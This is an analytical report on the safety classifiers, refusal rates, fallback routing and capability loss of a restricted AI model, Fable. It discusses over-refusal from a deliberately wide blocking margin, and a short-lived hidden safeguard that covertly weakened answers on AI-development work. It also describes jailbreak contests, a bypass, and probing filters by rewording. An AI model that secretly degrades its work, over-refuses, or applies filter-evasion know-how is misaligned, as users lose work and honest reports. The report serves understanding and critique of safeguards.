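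Sharma and colleagues used the rules to generate training examples. A helpful-only model wrote requests on topics from both lists, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed accidental refusals. The researchers produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these. They also added jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model past its safeguards, including new ones generated by an AI model. They then mixed in harmless material from outside contractors and trained a language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

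The permitted list protects ordinary users. Without it, nearly all the chemistry in the training data would be labeled "harmful", and the classifier would probably learn to block chemistry in general. Sharma and colleagues call such a list essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

For Fable's cyber filters, Anthropic began with a set of prohibited exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks from repeated rounds of automated testing. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, since these make large-scale abuse possible. Legitimate programming jobs can be just as long, so the classifier has to distinguish them from abuse even where they look most alike.

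The 2025 system had one classifier that checked only the request and another that checked only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with one "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the request as the model writes. This makes disguised misuse easier to detect, because an answer may look harmless when read without the request.

A developer can change what a classifier blocks by editing the rules, but this is slower than editing a system prompt. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a revision that took several weeks. The company rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and produced new training data. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic had launched Fable with almost all biology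 blocked because it estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would delay the release by weeks or months.

### Refusals and computing costs before Fable

Sharma and colleagues built their first prototype mainly to see whether classifiers could withstand determined attackers. It refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. They then expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller underlying model. On 5,000 real conversations, the improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, under 5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers.

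Those figures are for chemical weapons only. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method with rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The choice of subjects therefore seems to affect users at least as much as the quality of the classifier. The chemical filter's increase was small on average but more noticeable on chemistry questions.

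Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems, including their rebuild of the 2025 design. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost of the filters (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
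| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a combined score | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The saving in computing is large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the last system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, so the company can afford to screen everything. This may indirectly help users, because a developer that spends less on the first check can spend more on the second, and Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally caught more attacks at the same false positive rate.

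The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but it is only about a third lower than the rebuilt 2025 design's 0.073%. The two published figures also measure different things, since the 0.38% comes from a sample of whole conversations and the 0.05% is a share of individual queries. Adding the probe raised refusals slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%, so that step mostly helped by reducing computation.

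The evidence on security is also limited because serious jailbreaks were rare. At the rate found for the 2025 design, 198,000 attack queries would have produced between three and four. Finding only one is encouraging but could be luck.

These refusal rates can't be used to estimate Fable's, because the earlier filters blocked requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, which hardly any customers make. Fable's filters cover much more, including hacking and, at launch, most of biology and chemistry.

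### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Lowering this threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives, then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. For example, the system could raise the refusal rate by no more than half a percentage point on WildChat conversations with several turns, and by no more than 5 points on OR-Bench, a test made of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

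For Fable, Anthropic seems to have reversed these priorities. It says in the system card that it put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards. The result was an unusually wide safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the margin by placing requests on a line from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous, with ambiguous ones, such as a search for security flaws that might be for defence, in between. A perfect classifier could start blocking exactly where the ambiguous requests begin. Because the real classifier makes mistakes, Anthropic adds a margin by starting earlier, among requests that are probably fine.

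Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It knew this would frustrate users, but accepted that so it could offer the model's other abilities widely. The newsletter Understanding AI considered Fable's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. According to its article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus the day after the launch. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer.

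A wide margin also helps protect against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the filters, and with a wide margin, the content just beyond them is probably harmless. Anthropic says the best-known bypass of Fable was of this kind. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one. The US government imposed export controls in June after it discovered their report. When Anthropic investigated, it found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

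This is decent evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though by its own account the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. The company acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more of ordinary programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

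The margin makes it harder to say what counts as a mistake. A classifier may block a legitimate request because it misreads the request, because the request falls in the margin, or because Anthropic withholds that whole kind of dual-use work from the public. Better training can reduce misreadings, and a less cautious threshold can shrink the margin, but a virologist whose work is dual-use needs an exemption. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, blocking a harmless request inside the margin is not a false positive, even though the user still loses the answer. This is how the company could report a wider margin and fewer false positives at the same time.

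### Resistance to attack

The filters also seem hard to defeat. Anthropic expected Fable's cyber filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Participants in a public contest that offered rewards for jailbreaks had made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once. Two attempts succeeded on single tasks, both among the simpler ones. An automated attacker that Anthropic built got Fable to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual filters.

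The public contest tested Opus 4.8 behind similar filters, not Fable itself. A smaller private contest used Fable, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. Participants in both contests worked under restrictions that a real attacker would not face, such as having no access to the programming interface.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute made more progress, getting answers to individual questions about hacking within hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes carry an attack through several steps. They had not reliably completed a long attack when Fable launched, and were still working on it. By 30 June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak, though it thinks making any model completely secure is probably impossible. It says it aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

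### An illustration of base rates

Even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, this happens:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
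| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

About 99% of the blocked requests (9,999 of 10,098) are harmless. The filter lets 99% of harmless requests through, but there are so many of them that the remaining 1% far outnumber all the harmful requests.

A lower false positive rate would reduce the share of blocks that are mistaken. Better detection would hardly change it, because the filter already catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the filter would block about 500 harmless requests per million, and roughly five blocks in six would still be mistaken. The rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the blocks to be correct.

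Suppose, with the same numbers, that Anthropic widened its safety margin by lowering the threshold until the filter caught the last harmful request. If this doubled the false positive rate, the company would stop one more harmful request per million and block about 10,000 more harmless ones. That may well be worth it if the one request could help someone make a biological weapon. The case is much weaker if the request concerns a software flaw that older models can also find. A single margin for all subjects would therefore make little sense, and Anthropic has adjusted its biology and cyber filters separately.

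### An illustration of session length

Anthropic's launch figure, under 5% of sessions interrupted, is an average, and sessions vary greatly in length. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that every session has 20 requests and that the filters interrupt 5% of sessions. If each request has the same chance p of triggering a block, independently of the others, then

1 − (1 − p)^20 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.0026, or about 0.26% per request. A session with 200 requests then has a chance of interruption of

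1 − (1 − 0.0026)^200 ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. At 100 requests it is about 23%. The filters treat each request exactly as before, but the longer session gives them more chances to interrupt. A person who asks a few questions a day might rarely notice a filter that regularly stops someone who leaves Fable to work on a large program.

The calculation assumes that requests are independent, but requests in one session usually concern the same subject. Some long sessions therefore never touch on a blocked topic, while others trigger the filter with the first request. In the extreme case where 5% of users always triggered the filters and everyone else never did, the interruption rate would stay at 5% however long the sessions were. Differences between users therefore tend to make the true figure for long sessions lower than 40%.

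Other features of the system could make a block more likely. The filters check the whole conversation, so a suspicious file or search result can still contribute to a block many requests later. The filters may also become more likely to trigger as a task develops, as they did on ExploitBench. Once they have triggered, the next request is more likely to be blocked too. Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to Fable may be blocked again while the original request is still in the conversation.

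## What happens to a blocked request

If the filters flag the programmer's question about the crashing image viewer, Anthropic could refuse it, leaving the programmer without an answer but aware of what happened. It could send the question to a weaker model and tell the programmer, as it now does with most of Fable's blocked requests. It could also let Fable answer but secretly make the answer worse. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard of this kind, only for the development of advanced AI models, and withdrew the safeguard within two days.

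### From refusals to fallback

Anthropic's filters used to stop the answer and leave the customer's software to handle the refusal. An early version of Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Handle streaming refusals*, shows an answer that breaks off after one word, with a code but no message for the user. The software then had to remove or rewrite the flagged turn, or the refusals would continue.

With Fable 5, Anthropic made fallback the normal response in its apps. Anthropic argued at launch that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal from Fable. That seems right for a single question, since Opus 4.8 was the company's next most capable model. It is less obvious for a long job, where Opus 4.8 has to take over work that Fable started.

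Fallback applies only when a classifier blocks the request. If the model itself refuses, Anthropic returns the refusal as ordinary text and doesn't send the request to another model. A user whose harmless request is refused this way therefore has to rephrase it or choose another model by hand.

OpenAI used fallback in its coding tool, Codex, before Fable existed. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it used classifiers to look for signs of hacking and sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills. OpenAI promised in its documentation to add a notice to the command-line version of Codex first and to the other versions later, so early on some users could get GPT-5.2 without any sign of it on the screen. Google's Gemini API, according to its documentation, blocks the request instead. The developer gets a code with a reason, such as safety, and no answer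 from a substitute model.

### What a Fable user sees

Anthropic's own apps, including the programming tool Claude Code, switch models automatically when a request is blocked. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the app runs the blocked request again on an Opus model in the same conversation, shows a notice that the model has changed, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The model menu then stays on Opus unless the user switches back, so Opus also answers later questions in the conversation, even unrelated ones.

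Anthropic suggests editing the message before switching back to Fable so that it doesn't cause another block. This is easy if the user typed the text that caused the block, but much harder if the text was in a web page that Claude read and the user never saw.

Users can also turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation, and the user can reword the message for Fable or send it to a weaker model. This suits someone who wants only Fable's work, but a block during a long overnight job would presumably pause it until the user returned.

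Opus has its own filters and may also block the request. The user can then only edit the message or, for legitimate security work, apply for verified access to Opus.

### Which model answers

At launch, Opus 4.8 answered every request that was switched to another model. Now the substitute model depends on the request's subject, and some requests get no substitute. The table combines information from the help page and *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers. The last column applies to requests that the filters block before Fable has written anything.

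| Reason for the block | Model that answers | Does the API customer pay for the blocked attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking techniques, such as exploits and malware | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology, chemistry and other life sciences | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Development of frontier AI models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Attempts to extract Fable's reasoning | None | Yes |
| Other areas of the usage policy | Not stated | No |

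Anthropic does not explain why Fable's blocked hacking requests go to Opus 4.8 instead of the newer Opus 5, but a likely reason is that Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 4.8 also answers requests that Opus 5's own filters flag as a cyber risk. If Fable's blocked hacking requests went to Opus 5, its filters would often block them again.

Opus 5 is better at life science than Opus 4.8, so the change has made a biology block less of a setback for the user than it was in June, even where the filter is no more precise.

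Only requests that try to extract the model's private reasoning have no fallback. A rival could use that reasoning to train its own model, which Anthropic's filter against distillation is meant to prevent. In June, Anthropic sent suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, but it now blocks outright any attempt to extract the reasoning.

An honest developer can easily trigger this filter, typically with a prompt that asks the model to fill in a "reasoning" section before it answers, or a form with a field for its thoughts. The wording may also be in a tool description, where it is easy to miss. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation of the answer instead, or reading the summaries of Fable's thinking that the API can supply.

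### What a developer receives

Through the API, Anthropic returns a refusal by default. The response has HTTP status code 200, which means success, along with a stop reason of "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Software that checks only for errors will miss it, so a company could run a product on Fable for weeks with nothing wrong in its error logs while some customers got empty answers.

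The developer can learn from the category which policy area was involved, but not which passage set off the filter. The category can be blank when the block does not fit a named area.

To get a substitute answer, the developer has to ask for fallback in the request. Setting it to "default" lets Anthropic choose the model by subject, as it does in its apps. The developer can instead list up to three models, which Anthropic tries in order. This is useful for a company that has tested its product with one Opus model and doesn't want another. If the substitute is overloaded, the developer gets the refusal.

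The fallback setting covers only the request that contains it. An AI agent, a program in which the model uses tools to work through a task, may call other copies of the model for parts of the task, and each call needs its own setting. Without one, a block in a minor subtask can leave part of the result missing even though the main conversation appears protected.

Opus's input depends on when the filter acts and how the answer is delivered. If the filter blocks the request before Fable has written anything, Opus starts from the request. If Fable is partway through an answer that the user is watching appear, Opus continues from that text, so the finished answer contains text from both models. If the developer asked for the whole answer at once, Anthropic discards Fable's partial answer and Opus writes the answer from the beginning.

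Opus does not receive Fable's reasoning in any of these cases. Fable 5.1 stores its thinking in blocks that only Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can read, and the API drops them for every other model. Opus receives the conversation and the code, but not, for example, the reasoning that led Fable to reject an obvious solution an hour earlier. In a long programming task, losing this reasoning could matter more than the difference in skill between the two models, though Anthropic has published no measurement of the effect.

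After a fallback, Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model answered and sends later requests in that conversation straight to it, if they have fallback switched on. Anthropic calls this sticky routing and uses it to spare customers from paying for attempts that would probably fail again. As in the apps, the drawback is that Opus also answers harmless questions that Fable could have handled.

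These later responses name the model that answered but lack the marker that shows a switch, because no switch took place on that turn. A careful developer can still tell which model answered, but the developer's customers can tell only if the product passes the information on. The label also helps testers, because a score that mixes Fable with Opus would be hard to interpret without it. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software records which model served each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

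### Who pays for a blocked request

If a filter stops Fable partway through an answer, Anthropic charges the customer for the input and for whatever Fable had written. If the filter stops Fable before the first word, Anthropic charges nothing for a cyber block but the full input price for a biology block. At Fable 5's launch price, without any discount for stored text, the input price for a conversation of 100,000 tokens is $1. The substitute answer from Opus is a separate charge.

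Anthropic says it charges for these refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Someone who sends thousands of variants of a forbidden request to see which one passes pays for every refusal. Anthropic limits the charge to the subjects in which it measured the fewest false positives as of September 2026. Cyber blocks are free, so the company evidently thinks its cyber filters produce more false positives.

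The policy is still hard on biologists. Anthropic deliberately blocks a large fraction of dual-use biology and does not recommend Fable for professional research in the field, so when a filter stops a virologist's legitimate question, Anthropic need not count it as a false positive. The virologist pays for that blocked question, while a programmer with an equally legitimate question about a software flaw does not.

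Fallback brings another cost, which Anthropic refunds in most cases. The API keeps a prompt cache, a stored version of the text a model has already processed, so that the model doesn't have to process a long conversation from the beginning at every turn. Each model has its own cache, so when Opus takes over, it has to build a new one for the whole conversation, and writing to a cache costs more than reading from one. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a credit that reduces the bill to what it would have been if the conversation had been with Opus all along. Fallback through the API applies the credit automatically, but developers who write their own retry have to claim it. Requests sent in batches get neither the credit nor automatic fallback.

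### The hidden safeguard on AI development

The launch post for Fable 5 listed filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, all of which visibly switched requests to Opus. The safeguard on AI development appeared only in the 319-page system card. It applied to work such as building the software that prepares a model's pretraining, spreading training over many machines, or designing AI chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. According to the passage, Fable would not fall back to another model, and the user would not see the safeguard at work.

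Anthropic gave three example methods. One was to modify the prompt, so that Fable received different text from what the user had written. Adding an instruction to keep the answer general would do this, although Anthropic did not say what changes it had in mind.

It could also use steering vectors, which act on the model's activations while it is computing the answer. In the basic version, the developer adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at some point in the model:

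h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is a direction that researchers have linked to some behaviour, and α sets how strongly v is applied. A common way to find v is to run the model on two sets of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and take the difference between their average activations. The weights don't change, and setting α to zero removes the effect.

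The remaining method was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the originals alone. A popular form of it replaces a large table of weights W with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are much thinner tables. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. B and A with a width of 8 have only 160,000 between them. A developer can train such an addition to make a model worse at one subject and load it only for flagged requests. Had Anthropic done this, Fable would have stopped having exactly the same weights as Mythos whenever the safeguard was active.

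Anthropic did not disclose which methods it used or how much weaker the answers became. It expected little effect on Fable's behaviour apart from less effective help with frontier models.

Some accounts of the safeguard were wrong about how it worked. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as a silent switch to a less capable model. A switch would have been simpler than what Anthropic had announced, and arguably less worrying, because the less capable model, Opus, would still have answered as well as it could.

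### How many requests it affected

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The 0.03% is a share of traffic, though *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) treats it as a share of developers. It doesn't include blocks by Fable's visible filters, which interrupted up to 5% of sessions at launch. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a session usually contains many requests.

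The 0.03% average also understates how much the safeguard would have affected the organisations it targeted. If they made up 0.1% of customers and each used Fable as much as the average customer, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers (0.03 divided by 0.1). AI developers probably use Fable much more than average, which would lower that share, but it would still be far above 0.03%.

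### Why Anthropic hid it

In the system card, Anthropic said it restricted this work because it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but that ban is least likely to deter the people most willing to break it. A spokesperson later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that national security was another reason. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own chips.

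None of this requires secrecy, but the argument for secrecy was that it would block fewer harmless requests from ordinary users. An attacker who sees a block knows the wording failed and can keep changing a few words until the block stops appearing. To resist this, a visible filter has to cover many harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones. A hidden safeguard doesn't reveal when an attempt has failed, so Anthropic could target it narrowly, with very few false positives, and release it sooner. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi accepts this reasoning about the outputs only, calling the hidden version the most user-friendly option compatible with what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

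The advantage was probably smaller than it looks. Much of this work has a measurable result, such as how fast code runs on a chip. A rival could give Fable and Opus the same task and become suspicious if the better model kept producing slower code. Comparing results takes more effort than reading a notice, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model could afford to do it.

### Why critics rejected it

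Ready, who runs a small travel app, had trained his own models to rank its search results. He did not expect to be a target, but Anthropic had given only a few examples of frontier development and no clear boundary. Techniques that were once used mainly in AI laboratories are also now common in ordinary software. If Claude gave him bad advice about one of his models, he could not tell whether Claude was confused, his problem had no solution, or Anthropic had weakened the answer.

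Whether a poor answer is likely to come from the safeguard depends on who is asking, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 5% of Fable's normal answers are poor, and that every weakened answer is poor. Among 10,000 answers to average customers, about 500 would be poor for ordinary reasons and 3 because of the safeguard, so a poor answer would almost certainly be an ordinary failure. For an organisation with 30% of its requests affected, 350 would be poor for ordinary reasons and 3,000 because of the safeguard, so about nine in ten poor answers would be deliberately weakened. Someone in Ready's position doesn't know which group he is in, so he can't rely on the reassuring average.

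thezvi makes a similar argument about the total cost. If the safeguard weakens 0.03% of queries but people worry about 3% of them, a hundred queries come under suspicion for each one that Anthropic alters. He would prefer a visible switch that catches ten times as many requests, because those users at least know that they are getting Opus and can plan around it.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, calls the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He asks why AI research could not have a classifier like the other subjects. The different treatment suggested to him that Anthropic was protecting its market position in the name of safety. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction whether or not it was visible. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability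 limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes his complaint that Anthropic would increase its lead by using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

thezvi defends Anthropic by pointing out that every AI company weakens some answers in ways users cannot see, since training discourages many kinds of content. This is true, but trained behaviour is much the same for all users, and outsiders can test for it and publish the results. The hidden safeguard acted only on certain requests, so one customer's test might have revealed little about the answers another was getting.

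### The reversal

According to Understanding AI, Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch. Flagged requests about AI development would now visibly switch to Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. On 11 June it rewrote the description in the system card and recorded the change in the corrections list at the front.

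Anthropic kept the restriction and warned that it would now catch more harmless requests, because a visible safeguard is easier to work around and so has to be broader. In the same announcement, it promised to make the biology and cyber filters trigger less often. Lambert welcomed the speed of the change but thought it had not fully restored trust. thezvi considered the matter mostly settled but thought Anthropic should have taken more responsibility for how the mistake came about.

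It is not known how many more harmless requests the visible version blocked. The Anthropic system card gives no new estimate of the share of traffic, and states only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development. By September, Anthropic counted AI development among the subjects with the fewest false positives, which suggests that the increase was either small or temporary. Anthropic also used the low number of false positives to justify charging API customers when the filter refuses their requests.

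## How much capability the public version loses

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so a gap between their scores on the same test can come only from the filters, the weaker model that answers when a filter blocks a request, or chance. Safety training may have made both versions less capable, but comparing their scores wouldn't show that. The gap is close to zero on most ordinary tests, larger on some technical tests, and very large on hacking tests.

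### Matched scores

Anthropic ran most of its tests on only one of the two versions, so direct comparisons are scarce. The table shows seven, as percentages, with an Opus model for reference. The first five rows come from Anthropic's June system card, the sixth from its September card, and the last from its product page for Fable 5.2.

| Test | Versions | Mythos | Fable | Opus | Fable's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
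| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 (Opus 4.8) | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 5 | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | 0.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 (Opus 4.8) | 0 |
| Toolathlon | 5 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 59.9 (Opus 4.8) | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 (Opus 4.8) | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 52.3 (Opus 5) | 5.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 5.2 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 58.7 (Opus 5.5) | 0.7 |

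In the two SWE-bench tests, the model tries to fix reported problems in real software projects. In OSWorld-Verified, it operates a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard, and in Toolathlon, it does office and business tasks with about 600 software tools. In the Terminal-Bench tests, it does technical jobs by typing commands.

The differences on the first four tests are too small to mean anything. On Toolathlon, Mythos solved 58.3% of the tasks on all three attempts, compared with 55.6% for Fable, but Fable solved 68.5% at least once, compared with 66.7% for Mythos. Two copies of one model could easily differ that much by chance.

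Anthropic gives each score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 1.6 to 2 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of about 2.3 to 2.8 points, so a loss of 5.1 points is roughly twice what chance would typically produce. In the older pair, Mythos 5 scored 45% on the same test and Fable 5 scored 42%. Chance could easily produce that gap, and a public leaderboard had Fable 5 at 44.5%, almost level with Mythos 5. Still, Mythos scored higher in all three comparisons on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.0, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

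Terminal-Bench-Science is noisier. In September its standard error was 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so the 0.7-point gap between the 5.2 models is consistent with either no loss or a loss of several points.

A loss of four or five points matters to a customer choosing between Fable and a cheaper Opus model, because that customer cares mostly about Fable's lead. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points and Fable 5 beat it by only 1.6, so the restrictions removed about 70% of the advantage. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, they removed about 60% of the lead over Opus 5. On SWE-bench Pro, they removed 0.3 points of an 11.1-point lead, or about 3%. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, so on these figures the extra money bought a lot for customers repairing software but rather little for those whose work resembled Terminal-Bench.

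### A formula for the expected loss

A Fable customer is really using two models, since Fable does most tasks and an Opus model does the ones that the filters block. If f is the share of tasks handed over, the simplest prediction is

expected score = (1 − f) × restricted model's score + f × fallback model's score

Subtracting this from the restricted model's score gives the loss:

expected loss = f × (restricted model's score − fallback model's score)

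The loss is therefore small if the filters rarely interrupt or if the fallback model is nearly as good. On OSWorld-Verified, for example, Fable would have lost only 1.6 points even if every task had gone to Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, the two models are 11.1 points apart, so a loss of 0.3 points suggests that the filters diverted about 3% of the tasks. This estimate is rough because of rounding and chance, but it fits Anthropic's statement that under 5% of customers' sessions involved a switch.

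For Terminal-Bench 2.1 there is no need to guess f, because Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable's trials hit a safety block and went to Opus 4.8. The formula gives

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 69.6 + 17.3 = 86.9

Fable actually scored 84.3. The formula accounts for 1.1 of the 3.7 points it lost and leaves 2.6 unexplained.

### Why Fable lost more than the formula predicts

Mythos attempted each of the 89 tasks five times, or 445 trials in total. If Fable did the same, the percentages mean that the filters stopped 93 of its trials and that it had about 16 fewer successes than Mythos. The average gap between Mythos and Opus would account for about 5 of those. The remaining 11 or so could have several causes.

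One possible explanation is that the flagged tasks included an unusually large share that Mythos could do and Opus could not. The flagged tasks need not have been harder, since a task that both models fail adds nothing to the loss. For this to explain the whole result, Mythos would have to lead Opus by about 18 points on the flagged trials and by about 2 on the rest. This is quite plausible, because the filters look for hacking, among other things, and Mythos's lead over Opus 4.8 is much larger than 5 points on most hacking tests.

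Opus may also have done worse because it joined partway through. In these runs it took over for the rest of the trial with Fable's unfinished work but not Fable's reasoning, whereas the formula uses Opus's score from trials it started itself. Terminal-Bench 2.1 also has time limits, so if Opus had to abandon Fable's approach, it might not have had time to try another. Taking over could also have helped Opus, because Fable may have done the hardest part before the filter stopped it.

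Chance could also explain the 2.6-point gap between the predicted and observed scores. If the trials are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is a little over 2 points, so a gap of this size is unremarkable. That standard error is probably somewhat too high, because all the models did the same tasks and some tasks are easy or impossible for all of them. Results for each task would make it much easier to tell these explanations apart, but the system card gives only the averages.

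Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a similar puzzle. Its 66 tasks emphasize subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation and making code run faster on graphics chips. If Opus 5 had taken over every flagged trial and performed as it usually does, the filters would have had to divert about 59% of the trials to lower Fable's score by 5.1 points. Some flagged trials would have gone to the older Opus 4.8, which lowers the figure if Opus 4.8 is worse at this test. Even so, it seems more likely that each diverted trial lowered the score by more than the average gap between the models. Because two tests now suggest this, the formula is probably best treated as a low estimate for long technical tasks.

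### What counts as a handed-over task

The formula is based on one model or the other doing each task, but a long task may have hundreds of turns. ProgramBench is an extreme case, in which the model receives a finished program and its documentation and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Anthropic did not give Fable 5 a separate score in June, because the model's cyber filters blocked this kind of work.

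When Anthropic tested teams of Fable 5.1 agents on ProgramBench in September, Opus completed at least one turn in 72% of attempts but handled under 1% of all turns. So f is 0.72 if one counts attempts and less than 0.01 if one counts turns. The second figure is closer to the share of the work that Opus did, but the first still matters because a single bad turn can spoil a program, and anyone watching would have seen a switch in most attempts.

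The capability loss depends heavily on how long Opus stays in charge. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it kept the job until the end, but on ProgramBench it evidently handed most jobs straight back. The ProgramBench setup was also more favourable than the normal product, because every blocked turn went to Opus 5, while a customer's blocked hacking requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic recommends using those ProgramBench scores only to compare ways of organising the agents.

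Task length affects both parts of the formula. Anthropic says in its launch post that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, so the gap between the restricted model and the fallback is widest on long jobs. Long jobs also give the filters more chances to interrupt. If a longer job doubled both the share handed over and the gap between the models, the expected loss would quadruple. Someone who asks short questions could therefore lose almost nothing, while someone who runs day-long programming jobs could lose a lot, even if both work on equally harmless subjects.

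### Hacking tasks

In a blocked subject, f approaches 1 and the public version becomes roughly the fallback model. The clearest case is ExploitBench, the test on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It awards up to 16 flags for progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic reports an average of 10.75 flags for Mythos 5 and 5.56 for Opus 4.8.

Since the filters stopped 407 of Fable's 410 attempts, the formula predicts 5.60 flags, about half as many as Mythos captured. Anthropic did not publish a score for Fable on any hacking test, but said Fable performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8.

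Opus's score of 5.56 is an upper estimate of what an ordinary Fable user gets, because Opus was tested with its safeguards off. Fable users reach Opus with its cyber filters on, and in another test of known flaws those filters stopped almost all of Opus's attempts. The filters are meant to keep these abilities from attackers, but they also keep them from security workers without special access.

How much better Mythos would have been depends on the task. In CyberGym, where the model must reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 78.1%. The gap is far wider in tests that require a complete attack. Blocking therefore removes the most capability from the work that Anthropic most wants to keep from the public. That is reasonable for a filter, though defenders sometimes need complete attacks too.

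The loss has also grown, though the public product did not get worse at hacking. Mythos 5.1 scored 12.61 flags on ExploitBench, according to Anthropic's September card. Fable 5.1, which is made from it, still sends blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so the gap between the restricted model and the fallback rose from 5.2 flags to about 7.

### Biology and medicine

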